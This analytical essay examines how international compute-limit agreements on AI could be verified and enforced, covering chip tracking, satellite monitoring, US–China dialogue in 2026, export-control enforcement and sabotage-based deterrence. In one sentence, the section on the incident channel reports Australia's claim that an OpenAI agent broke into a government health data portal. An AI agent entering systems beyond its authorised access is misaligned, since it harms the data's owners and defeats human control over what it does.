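Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and to let others monitor it. A secret run above that amount would violate the agreement. This is one of the easier AI rules to check, because inspectors need to know only how much compute a run used, not what the model is for.

How easily a violation could be detected depends heavily on the computing threshold an agreement sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying the limits, four of which specify a threshold. Two of these would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and ban runs above 10²⁷. A draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on the most capable systems, would start monitoring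 at 10²² and ban runs above 10²⁴.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a unit of measurement, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an average of 40 per cent of that rate, 10,000 H100s need about a month to do 10²⁵ operations and about eight years to do 10²⁷. If an agreement sets a high threshold for operations, a violator therefore needs a very large installation or must keep a smaller one secret for years. A low threshold covers more runs, but inspectors then have to look for smaller sites.

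A violator could misuse chips in a data centre that inspectors know about, or use chips they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a careful violator will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of secret runs in known data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, the violator's chance of being caught is 30 per cent.

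### Where are the chips?

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the supply chain could prevent secret chip production for years.

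Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, and it isn't evidence that any are. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and smuggled chips may be held by someone other than the buyer on the invoice, in a different country.

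China's total computing power is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported that a Chinese ministry put the country's computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. That is more than 6,000 times China's total in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is not evidence of a secret stockpile, but it does mean inspectors could not rely on public figures to check China's first declaration. Counting new production would never reveal chips that a state left out of its first declaration, although those chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

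#### Satellite images and electricity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They often get the precise location from a permit or another document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows how well this works once analysts know the location. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

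Of the cases here, the turbines come closest to an arms control success, because there was a legal limit, a photograph and a correction. But everyone already knew about the site. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and no image can show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Even in the United States, some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, according to Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Epoch AI also said that many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of compute.

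Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks more like that of an ordinary commercial building. Their figure comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so the real limit may be lower. But the study did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

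Unlike most buildings, data centres also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar demand, and there are far more candidates at lower power levels. The suspected state also holds the utility records, so this method depends on its cooperation.

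### What are known chips doing?

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, because none of this requires new technology. But a correct count doesn't show what the chips have computed.

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting that could detect a forbidden run. The operator logs all the work its chips do, and inspectors check the log by rerunning samples of it. The operator then has to show that too little chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 1.8 million chip-days in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for all but 16 per cent of them to rule out such a run. With 200,000 chips, they would have to account for all but 1.6 per cent. As the world builds more computing power,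 the accounting has to become more precise to rule out a run of a given size.

Running the work again requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak secret code or models, and the trade-off between transparency and security is most acute here. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could reduce the problem. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, and taps on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through them with the log, without showing that data to a human inspector. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker.

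Chips could also report information about themselves, such as their rough location, which can be estimated by timing signals exchanged with servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a state with physical access to existing chips might forge these reports, and that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. They thought a separate security device beside each chip could be ready sooner, after one or two years of development and another year of production and installation. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report still lists better protection against tampering as something engineers have to develop.

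### Would somebody talk?

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage the methods closest to being ready. They cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a rough guide to how often insiders expose a secret project in a closed state. About 460 people knew the programme's full purpose, if the share of staff with the highest clearance at the virus institute Vector was typical. It took nearly 18 years for one of them to defect with firm proof. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 informed staff would have about a 4 per cent chance each year of such a defection.

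One defection is a tiny sample, and AI researchers are probably harder to isolate than Soviet biologists were. Many have worked abroad or published their research, so former colleagues might notice if a group of them disappeared from view. For this reason, some proposals would have inspectors monitor where leading researchers work. But the Soviet figure is a reason not to assume that a secret shared by hundreds of people will soon come out.

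Intelligence agencies may already be able to detect much more than the public literature suggests. They can work without the permission of the state they are monitoring, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

| Source of evidence | Usable today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Yes, with the makers' help | Chips sold before tracking began |
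| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Electricity records | Yes, if the state cooperates | Many other users have similar demand |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes | Nobody knows how often they would succeed |
| Inspectors counting chips | Yes, if the state admits them | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Running logged work again | Needs research | Requires a computer both sides trust |
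| Power sensors and network taps | Needs research | Largely untested against a state |
| Reports from the chips | Needs research | A state might forge them |

### How three research groups judge the problem

Researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative all expect states to try hard to cheat, but their other assumptions differ.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that physically controls the chips and may spend billions of dollars evading the rules. They want monitoring to make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long. They also assume that the major powers badly want an agreement. Under those conditions, they think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because governments can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Most of the methods they describe would still take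 years to develop.

Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One would use the chips' own security features, two would use external devices, and three would rely on people. They expect that a determined state could get round the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

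In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume conditions that make verification harder. Developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Armies and intelligence services will also use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after the five years.

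Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic about the near term mainly because they expect governments to open their data centres. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even if governments insisted on protecting their most sensitive computing. The two reports therefore differ more about how much access rivals would grant than about technology. The three reports are not independent opinions, because Scher is also an author of the Oxford report and the researcher Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports.

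#### Better algorithms and scattered computing

All three groups worry that the size of a dangerous training run will shrink. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a compute threshold would have to fall to a tenth of its original level in a little over three years to cover equally capable models. Inspectors once looking for a site with 100,000 chips would then have to look for one with 10,000, close to the limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give for satellites.

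Developers can also divide a single run among data centres in different places, though today this reduces efficiency somewhat. If that loss became small, inspecting only the largest data centres would not be enough, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small ones. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings. Tracking every chip works equally well whether a violator needs a thousand chips or a million, provided few escaped the original count.

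### How likely is discovery, and how soon?

The three reports describe what could expose a secret project, but none gives a probability of exposure. The closest published figures come from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In its *Plan A* scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control all advanced chips and regulate the pace of AI development.

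*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one team member's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. That would be about 100,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. If they performed like H100s, they could complete even a run of 10²⁷ operations in under ten months. The post's author also estimates a risk of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or is on course to do so.

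Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent and the 0.5 per cent above are shares of different things. Both figures are estimates of how much a violator could hide, not for how long. They also depend on the American government making only good decisions and on auditors being in every licensed data centre. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says many of its members had different intuitions.

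According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), IAEA safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and without a record of past cases, nobody could tell whether a monitoring system met one.

#### Adding methods together

Suppose four detection methods each catch 40 per cent of violations, independently of one another. A violation would escape all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they would catch about 87 per cent.

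In practice, detection methods often miss the same violations. Suppose that a quarter of violations are out of reach of all four methods, and that each method catches 53 per cent of the others. Each still catches 40 per cent of all violations, but together they catch only 71 per cent. If half of all violations are out of reach, the combined figure falls to 50 per cent, even if each method catches 80 per cent of the rest.

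Inspections, electricity records and reports from chips all rely on a government's cooperation, which it could withdraw, as Russia did when it refused inspections under New START. A refusal would at least be a warning, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat it as a violation in itself.

Using more methods also raises the risk of false alarms. If each of the four methods flags a compliant state 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 per cent. Inspectors could require two methods to agree before accusing a state, but they would then miss more violations.

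#### A race against time

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for "reliable" and "early" warning of violations, where "early" means before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. A method can detect violations reliably in the long run but still be too slow to give early warning.

Suppose a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month. The chance is 46 per cent over a year but only 26 per cent over six months, so a violator who can finish quickly is much less likely to be discovered. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s would finish in a month, so its chance of discovery would be 5 per cent. Discovery after the run is less useful, because the violator already has the model and can copy it.

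Preparations take longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent a month, a project that needed a new building would have a 71 per cent chance of being discovered within two years, before the run started. The monthly risk would probably be above 5 per cent during construction, when satellite images are most useful, and lower once the building was running. A government that already had undeclared chips and somewhere to run them would avoid most of this risk, which is why the first count of existing chips is important.

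### Is AI more like missiles or biology?

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and her fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe, compares technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply each technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest to reach when both problems occur together.

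Long-range missiles do well on both measures. Space rockets use similar technology, but a deployed missile is recognisably a weapon, and relatively few factories and bases handle missiles. Biology does badly because weapons work can pass for civilian research, as it did in the Soviet Union, and because hospitals, farms and food companies all need the same equipment and knowledge as weapons work.

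AI in general is much closer to biology, because the same chips can train a customer-service assistant or a system for planning cyberattacks, and companies, universities and armies all use them. But if a rule banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors wouldn't need to determine whether a run was civilian or military. Large runs also need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips from a handful of makers, which makes them easier to monitor than biology. That advantage will shrink if smaller runs become dangerous. AI's integration into the economy is a problem in either case, because inspectors would be working in buildings full of commercial and perhaps military secrets.

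### How much verification is enough?

No verification system will catch every violation, so governments have to decide what chance of detection they can accept. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that calling verification "adequate" is a political decision, a point that Daley (2026) takes up. Scientists can estimate how many violations a system would miss, but the estimate doesn't settle how much a missed violation matters or how much risk an agreement is worth. People who disagree about those questions can accept the same estimate and still reach opposite conclusions about the treaty.

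The negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1962 and 1963 centered on a dispute of this kind. Seismic evidence was still ambiguous, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing from conversations with American negotiators that Washington would accept that number. The Americans denied having said so. They had once asked for about 20 inspections and eventually lowered their request to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

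Neither three nor seven inspections would have come close to guaranteeing that a secret test was found. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, three of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 37 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better. But no calculation could show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. John F. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and some senators thought even seven inspections too few. Khrushchev had to deal with colleagues who regarded any inspection as spying.

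The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but left underground testing legal. Governments that cannot agree on inspections of data centres could similarly restrict only training runs too large to hide. Smaller runs would then remain legal, including some that might later prove dangerous.

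## What response to an AI violation do governments expect?

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build. Almost the only way to violate it would be to keep quiet about an incident, so neither government has had to say how it would respond to a violation. Most of the evidence of what they expect is therefore indirect.

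### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the few sentences of a White House fact sheet that give the American terms. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by November, and set up the incident channel. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave much the same account in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither the fact sheet nor Xinhua's report mentions verification or consequences. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

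An incident channel is for accidents, and a government that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have no reason to report it. In 2026 Australia said that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into a government health data portal. If a similar agent got into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent a crisis. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, so even this modest arrangement involves a trade-off between transparency and security.

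The channel may also be closed when the two governments most need it. Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022 because the Speaker of the US House had visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since.

#### The November meetings

China's commerce ministry counted a session during trade talks in September as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next was due by November, when Trump and Xi were to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command",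 according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would not show either government whether the other was using them.

Trump met Xi on 19 November and told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

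Bessent was more specific that day, but he described the result in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that both sides agreed that a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version of the rule but might not break the second, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control.

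Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Monitoring it would be very difficult. An officer who spends two seconds approving each target a computer suggests is still involved in the decision. Another government could not tell from satellite images, or even from a strike on its own forces, whether an officer had spent two seconds or an hour on each target. A state that broke this rule could reasonably expect to escape detection and, if accused, could argue about what "involved" means.

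### Does either government expect the other to comply?

American officials have said little in public about whether China would keep an AI agreement. Trump came closest in September, when he suggested that China wanted limits for its own advantage. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up". He distrusted China's motives for negotiating but did not predict that it would cheat. His remarks do suggest that he would resist letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

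Bessent's direct comments on China's reliability have been about trade. In June 2025 he said that China had a choice whether to be a reliable partner (Hordern and Leonard, 2025, *Bessent says China has a ‘choice’*). By December he was saying that China had so far done everything it had negotiated with Washington (O Povo, 2025, *Bessent destaca compromisso da China em acordos com EUA*). In a November 2026 speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Bessent had helped negotiate the trade deals and had reason to present them as a success. A good trade record is also weak evidence about secret AI work, because American officials can count the farm goods that China buys.

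Chinese officials have been warmer in public. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that both sides had to take concrete action on what they had agreed. Commentators were less trusting. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and other commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI further, as it later did, and argued that this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

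Foreign governments also have to guess how long an American promise will last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thought Beijing saw Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If Lee is right, Chinese leaders may expect a mild response to a violation while Trump is in office and a harsher one later. They may also expect a later president to abandon the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that would make the agreement less valuable to China today and cheating more attractive.

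These are outsiders' interpretations of Beijing. Both governments keep their private expectations secret, and public remarks are a poor substitute because officials who want an agreement will stress the other side's good faith, while those who oppose it will stress the danger of cheating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, gave a reason for doubt that does not depend on anyone's honesty. She said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing with each other.

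### What do chip controls suggest?

American export controls on AI chips provide the closest existing evidence of how a government responds when others evade a restriction on AI. Because the controls are one country's rules, China does not violate an agreement when a Chinese company obtains smuggled chips, though the company may be helping someone break American law.

#### How many chips get through?

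In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Many buyers shared these chips, but if one project had all 140,000 and they performed like H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two days and one of 10²⁷ in about seven months.

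The width of the range is as informative as the median. If specialists cannot say whether smugglers moved 10,000 chips or 200,000, a government could reasonably conclude that it could acquire tens of thousands without anyone knowing exactly how many it had. It would have less reason to think it could then run them together in one place for months unnoticed, because a large data centre is easier to find than a crate of servers.

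Few officials were looking for violations. Grunewald and Fist reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a major smuggling route.

Chinese companies could also legally get round the controls by renting time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. An AI agreement that counted only the chips inside each country would also miss computing power rented abroad.

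#### What happens to those who are caught?

On 8 December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds.

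The two announcements do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can license a sale and still prosecute people who sell without a licence. But anyone in Beijing watching that day would have seen the US government prosecute some traders, who faced prison, while imposing no penalty on the Chinese government and offering China the chips the traders had been smuggling.

Washington has also suspended a restriction under pressure. In late September 2025 it extended its technology controls to subsidiaries of already restricted Chinese companies. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. At the end of the month, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. This is close to what Iklé meant when he said that a violator might "discourage" a reaction, although China had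 violated no arms agreement and gave something up in return. Chinese officials now know that threatening American supplies can get an American restriction suspended within weeks, and they would probably remember that if Washington threatened sanctions over an AI violation.

Officials have suggested that other restrictions will lapse. In November 2025 Bessent said China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's best, in one or two years, once newer products had overtaken them (段, in *輝達最強晶片也可能賣中國？*). A year later Trump put the wait at two or three years. A buyer that expects a ban to end has less need to smuggle chips, but also less reason to think Washington considers them too dangerous to sell.

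The record also includes some firmness. The November rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, even though China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. A government determined to avoid a quarrel would have waited. Yet Trump reportedly put off tougher limits at the same time, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he said that you would not want to "insult China" just before a visit. Bessent complained about delays at the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling chips to China. A foreign government estimating q, the chance of a serious response, would have had to guess which of these men would prevail at any given time.

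Beijing might guess wrongly if it used American enforcement of chip export controls to predict the response to a treaty violation, because export controls are partly about commerce and an AI treaty would be about safety or military power. An American president could overlook smuggled chips and still react fiercely to a secret project that he thought might overtake the United States. No publicly known Chinese document shows what Beijing has concluded from the chip controls.

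#### A penalty already in use

Cutting off advanced chips would be an obvious punishment for an AI violation, but Washington has less left to threaten China with because it already withholds its best chips. In November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to build their own chips.

American officials disagree about how much a complete cut-off would hurt China. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, which would make the loss severe. Trump has said that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". In the earlier example, a government gained 100 by cheating and lost 200 if punished, so a 33 per cent chance of punishment was enough to deter it. If its own factories could make up half the loss, the chance would have to exceed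 50 per cent.

Miller found that the threat of American sanctions deters governments that depend on the United States, but this may not carry over to China. China depends to some extent on American chips, but it is spending heavily to reduce that dependence, and the United States depends on Chinese rare earths. A smaller country that gets its chips, cloud computing and military protection from the United States would be much more like the governments Miller studied.

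Washington could gain some leverage by selling China more chips. If an agreement gave China reliable access to better chips, China would have something to lose by violating it. But after a violation, China would still have the chips it had already bought and could use them for the forbidden work.

### Would it help to agree on penalties in advance?

Researchers have proposed several responses to violations of AI agreements. A state considering a violation would judge each response by whether it expected anyone to carry it out in time. The entries below are rough judgements for a dispute between two nuclear-armed powers.

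| Response | How soon it would hurt | Evidence needed | Cost to the punisher | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent inspection or formal warning | Days or weeks | Reasonable suspicion | Low | Low |
| Cutting off chips and other trade | Months or years | Enough to persuade allies and companies | High | Moderate |
| Resuming the banned work | Months | Enough to persuade its own legislature | High | Moderate |
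| Covert sabotage | Days to months, if spies already have access | Enough to persuade a few leaders | Low unless the victim retaliates | High |
| Open attack on data centres | Hours, once ordered | Overwhelming | Possibly catastrophic | Extreme |

Iklé already thought that resuming the banned work was a weak deterrent. It would be even weaker in an agreement that both sides had signed because they thought the technology itself was dangerous. If one country secretly trained a model that might escape human control, a second country could not make itself safer by training another. A violator that knew its rival believed this would doubt that the rival would respond by training its own model.

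Daley favours graduated steps that the parties agree on in advance. These might begin with a demand for an explanation, followed by an urgent inspection, a suspension of chip sales, and then wider sanctions. Such a schedule addresses Iklé's worry that democracies would lose interest. Leaders would not have to invent a policy during a crisis, and a mild first step is easier to take when the evidence is incomplete. The schedule also gives an innocent government a chance to clear itself before anyone does serious damage.

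The main problem with a response that escalates in steps is time. If there were four steps, a month apart, a violator discovered on the first day of a month-long training run could finish as the second step began, two months before the harshest. The schedule would have to be much faster than those in arms agreements that deal with missiles and factories, or start during preparations for the run, when investigators are less sure what they are looking at.

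Someone also has to decide that a response is due. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so neither needs to fear a penalty that requires the council's approval. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal formally complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over the objections of Russia and China.

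The Iranian case supports both sides of the argument about automatic penalties. The procedure worked as its drafters intended once the Europeans started it. But they waited six years to do so, even though Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, after the United States left it. Russia and China then refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic penalty still needs a government willing to start the process and others willing to apply the result.

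Responding to a violation of an AI agreement would also be difficult because the parties have so much other business with each other. Trump and Xi's meetings in 2026 also dealt with Iran, rare earths, Chinese purchases of American coal, and tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Each of these gives Washington something it could withhold, but also gives some American farmer, miner or manufacturer a reason to lobby against withholding it. China is in much the same position.

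### Would anyone believe a threat to destroy data centres?

MIRI's draft agreement goes much further, with responses ranging from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

The proposal follows from MIRI's view that an AI system far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, including its builders. If so, sanctions that begin to hurt a year after such a system exists would be useless. The response has to stop the project, and punishing the government behind it matters much less.

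An attack would be quick once a leader ordered it, but it would have to come before the violator had a finished model to copy. After that, destroying chips would not get rid of the model, though it would still help somewhat because a large model needs many chips to run.

A military strike would require far stronger evidence than sanctions would. A leader who bombed a data centre that turned out to be running a weather model would have started a war by mistake. After the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, other governments would be slow to accept intelligence they could not check. If MIRI's rules covered more small data centres, investigators would more often have to judge sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings.

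One objection to threatening military strikes is that neither the United States nor China would bomb the other over a training run. If both governments know this, the threat deters neither of them. It might still deter a weaker state without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector, but the agreement would be unenforceable against the two countries most able to break it.

MIRI's supporters can answer that governments have risked nuclear war before, when they thought vital interests were at stake. Survival is a vital interest, and a government convinced that AI threatened it would have little to lose by attacking. This reply is logically sound, but it applies only to governments that are convinced of the danger. In 2026 Trump was still describing AI mainly as a race that the United States was winning. Chinese officials listening to him would have little reason to think he would risk nuclear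 war to prevent a large training run, although he might risk a good deal to avoid losing the race.

Even a government that believed in the danger would have to convince its rival that it did. It could do so by slowing its own work to its own disadvantage, or by letting inspectors see its most advanced projects. A threat alone would not be enough, because a bluffing government would make the same threat.

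### Could rivals sabotage each other's projects?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position, since each has the means and a strong reason to disrupt the others' projects.

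States might use this kind of sabotage against a target that has broken no agreement, but they could also use it to enforce one. It has some advantages over sanctions. A few leaders can order it without persuading a legislature or an ally, and they can act on intelligence that they would never publish. If it works, it takes away what the violator was trying to gain.

But the threat of losing the gain may not deter a government, even if it thinks it will probably be stopped. Suppose a secret project would bring a government a net gain of 100 if it succeeded and a loss of 30 if a rival stopped it. The government will go ahead unless it sees at least a 77 per cent chance of being stopped. The rival would have to find the project in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each step has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is only 73 per cent, so the government goes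 ahead. Sabotage deters better when the project is very expensive or when other penalties follow.

Sabotage is also not guaranteed to work. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Sabotaging a training run might likewise delay a violator by a few weeks, after which it would restart from a saved copy and look harder for spies.

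A saboteur cannot easily demonstrate its ability beforehand either, because the other side will repair any flaw the saboteur reveals. The would-be violator therefore has to estimate the danger without seeing the evidence, and it may guess too low. Even after covert sabotage, a government will not learn that violations are punished if it thinks faulty software caused its training run to fail.

#### Critics and replies

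In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first to stop a rival from completing a bid for AI dominance. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, while such a bid may look like ordinary commercial research until very late.

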